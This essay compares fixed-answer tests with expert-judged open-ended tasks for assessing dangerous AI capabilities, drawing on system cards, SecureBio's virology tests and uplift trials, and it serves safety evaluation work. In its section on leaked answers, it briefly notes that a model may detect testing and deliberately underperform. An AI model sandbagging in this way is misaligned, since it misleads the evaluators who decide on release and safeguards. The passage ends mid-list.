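# Fixed-answer tests and open-ended expert judgment in assessing dangerous AI capabilities

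## What is scored in a hazard assessment, and how

A hazard assessment tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, often with outside evaluators, and use the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. They publish part of the evidence in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model.

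The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from the AI companies' industry body, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behavior as the risks to assess. Biological assessments examine whether a model could help someone obtain, grow or release a dangerous pathogen, and chemical assessments examine whether it could help someone make or spread a toxic agent. Nuclear assessments, which developers usually pair with radiological ones, cover help with building a nuclear device or dispersing radioactive material. Cyber assessments examine whether a model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended computer systems. Most of the published evidence comes from biology, so its findings about test formats may apply less well to the other domains than they seem to.

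Developers tie the results to thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon. Once a model may have crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic filters its use, controls access to it and protects it against theft. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, which can affect internal work as well as release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical cyber level for an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Four weeks later it released the model,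 rated Critical for cyber, with stronger protections.

### Uplift

The thresholds for misuse turn largely on uplift: how much better a person does a task with the model than with other available resources, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

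U = HAI / H

HAI is how well people perform with the model, and H is how well people perform with ordinary tools. If 50 of 100 students complete a laboratory exercise with the model's help and 20 of 100 complete it with the internet alone, U, the ratio of HAI to H, is 2.5.

The ratio U should be reported with the two success rates, because it doesn't show how many successes the model adds. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 in 100 gives U = 5, while a rise from 40 in 100 to 80 in 100 gives only U = 2, though it adds forty successes rather than four. When H, the unaided success rate, is zero, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that the model has made a task newly possible. In a small study, H can be zero by chance. If none of 20 people succeeds unaided, the true unaided rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

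An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who do not. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the model works alone, because a person with a model may be doing little more than passing on its output. These trials can take months, and new models are released faster than that, so much of the evidence in a system card comes from tests of the model alone, in which testers score its answers and infer uplift from the scores. Testers also cannot ethically run the harmful task, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills and have to argue that the tasks are similar enough to support the inference.

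### One laboratory task in five forms

A routine undergraduate cloning experiment shows how much the form of a question matters. A student who wants harmless laboratory bacteria to glow green inserts the gene for a fluorescent protein, 720 DNA letters long, into a plasmid, a ring of DNA 3,000 letters long that bacteria will copy. One enzyme cuts the ring open, another joins the gene to the cut ends, and the bacteria take up the result. The ring also carries resistance to an antibiotic, so only bacteria with a ring can grow on a plate containing it. The student gets plenty of colonies, but hardly any glow, and on checking finds rings without the fluorescent protein gene.

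| Form | What the model must do | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the likeliest cause: the cut ring closed again without the gene; the plate lacked antibiotic; the bacteria died; the gene was too short to copy | Picking the ring that closed again |
| Multiple response | Mark every change that would raise the share of rings with the gene: two cutting enzymes that leave mismatched ends; removing the phosphates from the ring's cut ends; more gene relative to ring; twice the antibiotic; a longer wait before counting colonies | Marking the enzymes, the phosphates and the extra gene, and nothing else |
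| Exact answer | Work out how many nanograms of gene to mix with 50 nanograms of ring, for three copies of the gene per ring | 36, within a set tolerance |
| Free response with a rubric | Explain in a paragraph what went wrong and what to change | Each criterion that the paragraph meets, such as naming the cause, giving a remedy and proposing a control sample without the gene |
| Full plan | Plan the whole experiment, from ordering the DNA to proving that the bacteria carry the gene | An expert's opinion that a student could follow the plan and that it would work |

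The person who writes the multiple-choice question decides which answer is correct before any model sees it, and a program then compares the model's letter with the writer's. The multiple-response question works the same way, except that the writer has to decide whether each of five statements is true. One of those decisions is somewhat difficult, because extra gene helps only up to a point and the writer must decide whether that is enough to count the statement as true. Usually, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that several developers use, follows this rule.

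The exact answer comes from arithmetic (50 × 720/3,000 × 3 = 36), and the question writer adds only a tolerance and a unit. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that an answer key rejecting alternative units can make scores understate a model's real ability. For example, a strict grading program would mark "0.036 micrograms" wrong, although it equals 36 nanograms.

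These three forms are all fixed-answer scoring, which some authors call closed-form scoring. Someone sets the right answers, known together as the answer key, in advance.

Scoring with a rubric takes two stages. The rubric's author first lists separate criteria for a good paragraph, and a grader (a person or another AI model) then checks whether the paragraph meets them. Suppose a model suggests that the enzyme never cut some of the rings. That explains the student's plates well, but if the rubric lists only the re-closed ring, the answer earns no credit unless the grader departs from the list. SecureBio, an organisation that builds biosecurity tests for AI models, uses rubrics for its hardest questions. It describes a set of 96 questions on rare expert knowledge, with free-form answers and a rubric of things that each answer must and must not contain.

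Almost all the work of scoring a full plan happens after it is written. The tester can fix a scale in advance, but someone has to read the plan and rate it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives experts a feasibility scale from 0 (critical gaps or fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a credible end-to-end pathway that a motivated expert could carry out largely as written). A separate uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert's).

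OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols into questions with short written answers because it considered that version harder and more realistic (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Across AI testing as a whole, though, scoring against fixed answers is most common. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard test sets) on all kinds of subjects and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching to a set answer, 17.1% on an AI judge and 13.0% on human ratings. Only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone.

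### What guessing is worth

A model that knows nothing will still score about 25% on four-option questions. Suppose that it knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

If s is 62.5% and c is 25%, the corrected score is 37.5/75, or 50%. A corrected score of zero means the model did no better than blind guessing.

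The formula assumes that the model attempts every question and guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. A model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing right, so the formula subtracts too little. When a model refuses questions, the formula subtracts too much, because it treats each refusal as a wrong guess. On 60 four-option questions about hands-on biological know-how, OpenAI reports a score of 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra, rising to 90% if every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counts as a success. These scores imply about 38 right answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 errors. Correcting the 63.3% for chance gives a misleading 51%. On the 44 questions that Astra answered, it scored about 86%, or 82% after correction.

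Guessing rarely works on multiple-response questions. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of marks. If at least one statement has to be true, 31 remain, and a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 31 (about 3%). With ten statements, it succeeds 1 time in 1,023. However, multiple-response scores look low to anyone used to ordinary exams. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A score of 33% on a multiple-response test can therefore reflect the same knowledge as 80% on a true-or-false test, so a raw percentage means little unless the reader knows the question format.

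### Validity, reliability and two kinds of ceiling

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring or different graders give the same result.

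A test can be high in reliability and low in validity, or the reverse. Any two graders will agree that 36 nanograms is correct, so scoring that question is highly reliable. But the question is a poor measure of whether a model could rescue the student's experiment, because the student's problem was never the arithmetic. Asking for the full plan comes much closer to testing that ability, but graders agree less on the score. When Anthropic had chemistry experts rate the uplift from Claude Mythos 5.1, two put the model on a level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Such a spread can come from the graders, from vague instructions or from real uncertainty in the field, and three ratings are not enough to determine which.

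Benchmark developers have given validity little attention. Bean and colleagues found that just over half of the articles they reviewed (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and that fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These were general benchmarks, and validity matters more in a hazard assessment.

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. This has become common in biology. OpenAI considers one of its four tests for the High biological threshold possibly saturated and another close to it, and may retire both. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai says many biology tests are "pretty much saturated". A saturated test can still show that a new model is at least as good as the old ones, but not how much better it is.

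The grading ceiling is the level of quality above which a grader can no longer tell better work from worse. A teaching assistant can easily tell a cloning plan that forgets the antibiotic from one that includes it. But if two plans are sound and one saves three days with a trick the assistant has never seen, the assistant may score them equally or mistake the trick for an error. Scores then level off, or even fall, while the work keeps improving, and evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model has stopped improving.

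### Before the answer or after it

The five forms differ most in when the expert does the judging. With an answer key, the expert decides what counts as correct before the model answers. The expert can take a week over one question, look things up, ask colleagues and throw the question out if they disagree. After that, scoring takes almost no effort, and every model is held to the same standard. However, an answer key cannot give credit for a good answer that nobody foresaw.

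An open-ended task has many acceptable answers, so the grader must judge each one after the model gives it. The grader can recognise an unexpected solution if it lies below the grading ceiling, but must judge each answer without preparation and in limited time, and start again with every new model. SecureBio's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the difference in effort. SecureBio could run the model through all its fixed question sets, including one on everyday molecular biology close to the cloning task, ten times or more and report scores to a fraction of a percentage point. For the open-ended part, three experts with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model and produced a description in prose.

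Both fixed-answer tests and open-ended assessments depend on human judgment. Someone has to write the answer key for a fixed-answer test, and keys contain errors. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to disclose who wrote the key or rubric, what qualified them to do it and whether anyone checked their work. Someone also has to decide which score should cause concern. In one of OpenAI's newer tests, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Laboratory measurements supply the right answers, so the key doesn't depend on expert opinion. But OpenAI calls the threshold for that test difficult to set, and based a preliminary figure on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

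## The case for tests with fixed answers

Once a fixed-answer test has an answer key, no grader's opinion affects a model's score. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) call these the only tests that allow easy numerical comparison over time and across companies.

By June 2025, developers already relied heavily on fixed-answer tests. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages come from short lists (Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini), so adding or removing one test would change them considerably. Four of the eight companies in the survey, including xAI, had apparently published no biological evaluations.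 xAI has since started publishing them, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives results on all three tests described below.

The scoring rule for multiple-response questions leaves almost nothing to interpret. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), writes it as:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model marks. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they don't. Scoring still requires a program to read the model's letters, and that program can have faults. Reflection AI's test software showed models an answer format with a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the program treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI stripped the sign from every model's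 answers before scoring. This kind of fault is easy to correct for all models at once, unlike a grader's leniency on a particular day.

### What a test costs

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence about biological risk from AI: theoretical argument, tests of the model, uplift trials in real laboratories, and actual incidents. It estimates that a standard test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while an uplift trial with enough participants costs millions. Running a finished test on a new model costs a fraction of the development price, although a model that reasons at great length can still be expensive to test. If a test cost $200,000 to build and ran on 40 models, its development cost would be $5,000 per model.

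Researchers can't spread the cost of an uplift trial this way, because each new model requires new participants. SecureBio thinks they might manage one trial a year, which is too few to cover every generation of models. It argues that people who dismiss all model tests are asking for a quality of evidence that the field can't keep producing with its budgets and release schedules.

This is a good argument against waiting for uplift trials but a weaker one against expert judgment, because SecureBio's second tier also includes experts who question a model by hand. The 22 hours that its three experts spent with GPT-5.5 surely cost less than building a new test. Fixed-answer tests save money when they are reused. Reflection AI ran SecureBio's question sets on 13 models, three times each. At 22 hours per model, the experts would have needed 286 hours to question the same 13 models once, and they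 would have had to keep their standards constant throughout.

### WMDP and LAB-Bench

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and a section on cyber attacks. It was intended mainly for research on "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model. A broad inventory of facts is useful for this because researchers can check which ones the model has lost. WMDP is less convincing as a measure of practical help, as Ho and Berg found that many of the questions resembled a science quiz.

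The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench, also from 2024, to find out whether models could be useful research assistants in biology. Its multiple-choice questions cover working with DNA and protein sequences, planning cloning experiments, reading figures and correcting protocols. For the protocol questions, FutureHouse introduced an error into a published protocol and asked the model to find it. A harmless example might be a protocol for growing laboratory bacteria with the incubator setting changed from 37°C to 73°C, where the model has to identify why nothing grew.

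Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors closely resemble the ones people make. They also point out that someone doing the real experiment could look up the correct protocol. FutureHouse did not intend LAB-Bench to measure dangerous abilities. Developers adopted it to assess hazards because much harmful biology requires skill at ordinary biology.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to reflect practical laboratory work more closely. Each question describes a problem in the laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the test was developed. SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a virology conference, who had at least one year of graduate-level research experience and just under six years on average. Sixty-eight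 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with the help of a web search, which left 322, 221 of them with an image. From the start, SecureBio had excluded general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

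The student with the cloning experiment could supply a question in this style. A photograph shows a plate on which a ring of tiny colonies surrounds each large one, and the question asks which colonies to pick. Anyone who has done this a few times picks the large ones, because the tiny ones are probably not resistant at all and grew only where their neighbour had broken down the antibiotic. (This question would not have survived SecureBio's web-search check, since plenty of troubleshooting guides explain the effect.)

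In the multiple-response version of the VCT, each question has four to ten statements, and the exact-match rule applies. For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in their stated specialties and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. SecureBio also tested older models and found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median virologist in February 2024, more than a year before the test was available.

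The specialists' score of 22.1% on questions in their own field is low largely because of the exact-match rule. On five-statement questions, it would correspond to judging about 74% of single statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 85%. Under this rule, o3 scores about twice as high as the specialists with a lead of only 11 points on single statements.

Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and any one virologist will miss part of it. A model trained on the whole field's writing is, according to SecureBio, surprisingly good at reproducing the consensus. This also suggests that the keys aren't arbitrary, because models from several companies would be very unlikely to match arbitrary keys half the time. The models could still share a misconception with the people who wrote the keys.

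Scores have kept rising. GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026, higher than the score of any virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.5's successor. Other developers have reported higher scores, though not always under the same conditions.

| Who took the test | Score | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 22.1% | Questions matched to each person's specialty | SecureBio |
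| o3, April 2025 | 43.8% | All 322 questions | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52.0% | All 322 questions, ten or more runs | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | About 54% | Without OpenAI's Codex agent software | SecureBio |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | 56.4% | 107 text-only questions from a revised version | Reflection AI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 58% | Updated test software | Anthropic |
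| Grok 4.6, 2026 | 67.4% | Version and scoring rule not stated | xAI |

The scores in the table are only partly comparable. The July 2026 revision reduced the test from 322 questions to 279 but increased the number of text-only questions from 101 to 107, so SecureBio did more than delete questions. Grok's 67.4% may reflect a better model, a different version of the test or a more lenient scoring rule. Developers also interpret comparable scores differently. Anthropic treats any score at or above the virologists' 22.1% as notable, while xAI places Grok 4.6 below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses).

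SecureBio has built two other tests with the same design, both text-only. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the MBCT and 64.7% on the HPCT. The median expert, again answering questions matched to their specialty, scored below 33% on the MBCT and below 31% on the HPCT. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested exceeded those expert figures on both tests.

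Pairing a harmless test with a sensitive one in the same format is useful because a model that does well on the first and badly on the second may be holding back. Claude Opus 4, for instance, refused to answer over half of the questions on the MBCT and over 90% of those on the HPCT. It outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer, but those may have been easier than the rest.

### How precise a score is

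A test with 322 questions samples only a few of the problems that a virologist might run into. If 68 other virologists had written another 322 questions in the same way, the same model would have got a somewhat different score. The standard formula for this sampling error treats each question as an independent draw:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score p of 0.52 on n = 322 questions, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48/322) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so GPT-5.5's 52% is compatible with a score of about 46.5% to 57.5% on the wider pool of questions.

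The true error is probably a little larger, because each contributing virologist wrote several questions, and a model that does well on one person's favourite technique may get all of that person's questions right. With about five remaining questions per author, a correlation of just 0.1 between a model's results on questions by the same author would raise the error from 2.8 to about 3.3 points.

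SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. The ± 0.3% comes from ten or more runs of the same questions and measures how much the average score varies when the model answers them again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary a little from run to run. A model that always gave identical answers would have a margin of ± 0, even on a three-question test.

If GPT-5.5 had a 52% chance of answering each question correctly on every run, the score from a single run would vary by 2.8 points and the average of ten runs by about 0.9 (2.8/√10). The 0.3 figure, if it is the standard error over ten runs, therefore means that the model mostly gets the same questions right and the same questions wrong each time. More runs would push the 0.3 towards zero but wouldn't reduce the 2.8-point sampling error, which only more questions can reduce. Halving that error would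 take four times as many questions, or 1,288. At the rate SecureBio's virologists produced usable questions, writing that many would have taken about 270 virologists.

Two models can be compared more precisely than the 2.8-point sampling error on a single score implies, provided both took the same questions. Suppose one model gets 167 of the 322 right (52%) and another gets 180 (56%). If the scores came from two separate sets of questions, the four-point gap would have a sampling error of 3.9 points and would mean very little. But both models faced the same hard and easy questions, so only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. If the better model alone solved 27 and the weaker model alone solved 14, the error on the gap is about √(27 + 14)/322, or 2.0 points, and the gap is twice its error. This calculation requires each model's result on every question,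 not just the two totals.

Test software adds an error that neither 0.3 nor 2.8 covers. In September 2026 Anthropic updated its version of the VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 had led Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% with the old software, but trailed it by 55% to 59% with the new. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. That seems right, but then a lead of three or four points in another developer's system card may not be meaningful either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports only that the model differed modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests.

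### Saturation

WMDP hardly separates models that do well on it. Grok 4.6 answered 90.0% of the biology questions correctly and its predecessor 90.9%, but with 1,273 questions, the sampling error on each score is about 0.8 points. LAB-Bench still separates the two models, although Ho and Berg described it in 2025 as largely saturated. On its practical questions, the score rose from 71.1% for the predecessor to 80.7% for Grok 4.6.

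Ho and Berg found that most published multiple-choice biology tests had saturated fast, with models going from below the human experts to well above them in about two years. The tests may be informative, in which case some amateurs are now close to being able to cause serious harm with a model's help, or they may leave out too much of the real work for a high score to mean that. Ho and Berg could not decide between the two. They thought a poor score was a good sign that a model adds little risk, but found a high score highly ambiguous. They concluded that the companies' evaluations, taken together, gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because the same evaluations made it hard to rule out the danger.

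SecureBio replies that saturation is a nuisance that evaluators know how to handle. A test usually lasts for a few generations of models, and evaluators can link it to its harder successor as long as some models take both. If models A to D take the first test and models C to G take the second, evaluators can use the scores of C and D to connect the two scales and track progress from A to G. SecureBio concedes that replacing tests this often leaves researchers less time to validate each one.

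The remedy works for measuring progress, but not for measuring how close G is to being dangerous. A test can stop being useful for that second purpose long before it saturates. Models' scores on the VCT still differ widely, but leading models have been above Anthropic's 22.1% mark since 2024, so a rise from 52% to 58% doesn't change the result for a developer using that mark.

### Leaked answers

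If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can memorise them, and its score then overstates what it can do. One standard defence is to put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in the test files so that developers can filter them out of their training data and others can check whether they did. Another is to keep some of the questions private and compare scores on the public and private parts.

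The reliability of the second check depends on the number of private questions. With 200 public questions and 100 private ones, scores of 80% and 60% would leave little doubt that something had leaked, because the sampling error on that gap is less than six points. A gap of five points could easily be due to chance. Keeping the whole test private gives better protection and also keeps sensitive biology out of public view, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are good. SecureBio's compromise is to share such tests privately with independent auditors and to publish a detailed account of the method.

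Leakage makes a model look more dangerous than it is. SecureBio worries at least as much about errors that make a model look less dangerous. Testers may fail to get a model's best performance, for example because they didn't give it the tools that a determined user would. A model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. And a company whose release date depends on a low score has a reason to train for low scores while the underlying ability keeps growing. These problems aren't unique to fixed-answer tests, but a fixed test makes it easier to train for low scores because the company knows exactly what its model has to do badly on.

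### Recall and unwritten know-how

The most common complaint about fixed-answer tests is that they measure recall of textbook knowledge, and this is largely fair for WMDP. The VCT was designed to address it. Its questions draw on tacit knowledge, the kind that scientists pick up in lab meetings and from colleagues at the next bench, and the web-search check removed questions that a search could answer. Virologists with internet access still got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. Ho and Berg are sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this type, but they consider the VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

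SecureBio argues that models can learn things that seem unwritten to any one person because fragments of that knowledge are scattered across papers, online forums and patents. A model that has read all of them has something like the benefit of conversations with hundreds of specialists. This could be called very thorough recall, but for a hazard assessment the label matters less than whether a user could have got the same advice elsewhere. The virologists' scores suggest that it would have been hard.

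A novice might never get far enough to ask the kind of question in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and SecureBio accepts that asking one already takes some expertise. But tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance. Only trials with people can show whether a model's advice would then make the experiment work.

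Some laboratory skills are learned through practice, not words. A student learns how hard to press a pipette, or what healthy cells look like when they come loose from a dish, by practising for a few weeks and making mistakes. Written questions can't test such skills, with or without fixed answers, and some sceptics regard them as the main obstacle to misuse. Ho and Berg think these sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists who discuss these risks do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles.

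## The case for open-ended tasks judged by experts

Someone who wanted to cause mass harm would need a plan that works as a whole. Good advice on nine steps is useless if the tenth ruins the material, or if the plan assumes equipment the team cannot get. People who favour open-ended testing therefore argue that evaluators should ask for the whole plan, and that specialists who have done similar work should judge it.

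Anthropic designs much of its testing around this argument. It reasons that causing a catastrophe would take a long series of tasks that require knowledge and skill, often fail and contain many bottlenecks. It therefore focuses more on whether a model can help someone through the whole series than on what a single answer could do.

### What a plan reveals

Suppose the student with the glowing bacteria hasn't started yet and asks a model to plan the experiment. The student must first decide whether to cut and join the DNA by hand or pay a company to make the finished ring, gene included, which would skip the step that later went wrong. A model can't earn credit for suggesting the company on the multiple-response question about raising the share of rings with the gene, because that question assumes the student will do the cutting and joining.

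A good adviser also raises problems that nobody asked about. Two cutting enzymes that leave mismatched ends are the textbook choice, and a model that picks them would get full marks on a question about enzymes. But if one of them also recognises a stretch of DNA inside the fluorescent gene, it will cut the gene. The plan then fails, even though the enzymes suit the ring and the gene codes for the right protein. A test writer could ask whether either enzyme cuts inside the gene, but that would reveal the check that a model writing a plan has to think of unprompted.

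A planning task also tests whether a model can combine facts that a question set would test separately. Colonies that carry a working copy of the gene glow under blue light, so the student can find the right ones with a lamp instead of testing dozens one by one. A model might know about the glow and how to test colonies without connecting the two.

Open-ended tasks can also test whether a model can help someone over several days. For example, a student might come back on Thursday with an odd photograph because of a shortcut they took on Monday. In a long conversation, the model has to keep track of what the student did, ask for missing information and change the plan when something fails. The writer of a fixed-answer question has already done a large part of this work by picking out the relevant facts and putting them in one paragraph.

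OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives another reason to include people in the test: users rephrase their questions, correct the model's mistakes and follow up on promising answers, whereas an automated test puts each question in one prescribed way. A model's effect therefore depends on who is using it. Anthropic found when testing Claude Mythos 5.1 that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward into their plans. A test of the model alone would have missed this difference.

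### Two studies from 2024

OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, tested GPT-4 with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and a detailed scoring guide for each. A virologist with more than a decade of experience assessing threats scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again.

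The accuracy scale reflected the idea that a plan must work as a whole. A participant who missed a basic step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, however good they were.

| Average gain from access to GPT-4 (10-point scale) | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the answer includes all the key steps | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness: it includes the details needed to carry them out | 0.82 | 0.41 |

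None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI also found no time savings, no clear change in how hard people found the tasks, and low innovation scores in every group.

The biologists and students in the table used different models, so the table is weak evidence that experts gain more than novices. The biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which refused some of them. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'. OpenAI also warns that its students were older and better trained than typical undergraduates.

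The lack of significance is weak evidence that GPT-4 didn't help. Because OpenAI made many comparisons, it tightened its threshold for significance. If it counted every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, there were 50 comparisons, and the usual 5% threshold became 0.1% for each. At that threshold, a study with 25 people on each side has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.1 standard deviations, or 2.2 points on a task where scores had a standard deviation of 2. Detecting a gain of 0.88 points as reliably would have taken about 160 people on each side. OpenAI notes that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have been significant. It also argues that conventional statistics guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in a hazard assessment a missed danger may be far worse.

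Some of the gain may also have come from the way models write. GPT-4 produces long, detailed answers, while a person searching the web may leave out details they found and considered important. A grader who counts details will score the answer written with GPT-4 higher even if both people learned the same things. OpenAI itself raises this possibility for the completeness scores.

The study was also less open-ended than the argument for whole plans requires. OpenAI used a different biological agent in each of the five tasks so that nobody could combine the answers into a complete process. The tasks were specific enough to have correct answers, and participants did not have to choose among routes or make the stages fit together. OpenAI suggests that innovation scores may have been low because well-known techniques were sufficient.

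RAND, an American policy research institute, came closer to testing whole plans in a red-team study, in which people act as attackers. Mouton and colleagues (2024) had teams plan attacks, some with a language model and some with existing resources alone, and experts scored how viable the plans were. The plans made with a model were not measurably more viable, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that language models did not increase access to dangerous information at the time. OpenAI saw signs of a small increase in its own study. It suggests that the difference could come from its larger sample, unrestricted model, use of individuals instead of teams, much shorter sessions or different scoring. Given these differences, the two studies hardly contradict each other, and both tested models that are now very old.

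OpenAI's study also shows why such tests are expensive. Participants had to pass a criminal background check, sign a confidentiality agreement and complete training, and the biologists worked at a secure site where staff took away their phones. OpenAI found little room for savings, because most of the expense came from security and from the number of people and hours required. Each repetition also teaches a new group of people something about biological weapons, which more money would not solve, so OpenAI deliberately kept the sample small. A study that uses real threats can't include the hundreds of participants needed for statistical reasons while also keeping the number as low as possible for security.

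OpenAI also didn't publish the full set of tasks or the scoring guides, again for safety. Outsiders can see that the grading was blind and that a second expert confirmed it, but they can't judge whether a score of 8 justified OpenAI's concern. SecureBio shares its private question sets with independent auditors, and the same approach would work just as well for scoring guides.

### Scenario exercises with safer tasks

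Evaluators can avoid part of this conflict by choosing a task that requires similar skills but has a harmless or useful goal. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team consisted of a PhD biologist and someone skilled at using language models. The biologists on two teams were plant disease specialists, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. If the model could replace scarce expertise, the generalists should have done about as well as the specialists.

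The generalists nearly matched the specialists, who scored slightly higher. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' reports apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. The specialists' remaining advantage was in small technical points, such as a trade-off, which the model had not mentioned, that arises when several resistance genes act on connected pathways. This is the same kind of omission as the enzyme that cuts the student's gene, and it was found because people who knew the subject were working on a complete plan.

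But five teams are too few for a firm comparison. Even if specialists and generalists did equally well with the model, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten by chance. The lack of a clear gap is equally weak evidence that the gap has closed. A stronger test would have included specialists and generalists working without the model, to show how far apart they normally are.

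Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next model in November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions for approved users in biology and cybersecurity. This time the teams worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths (a group of metals used in magnets and electronics). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card:

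- A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score.
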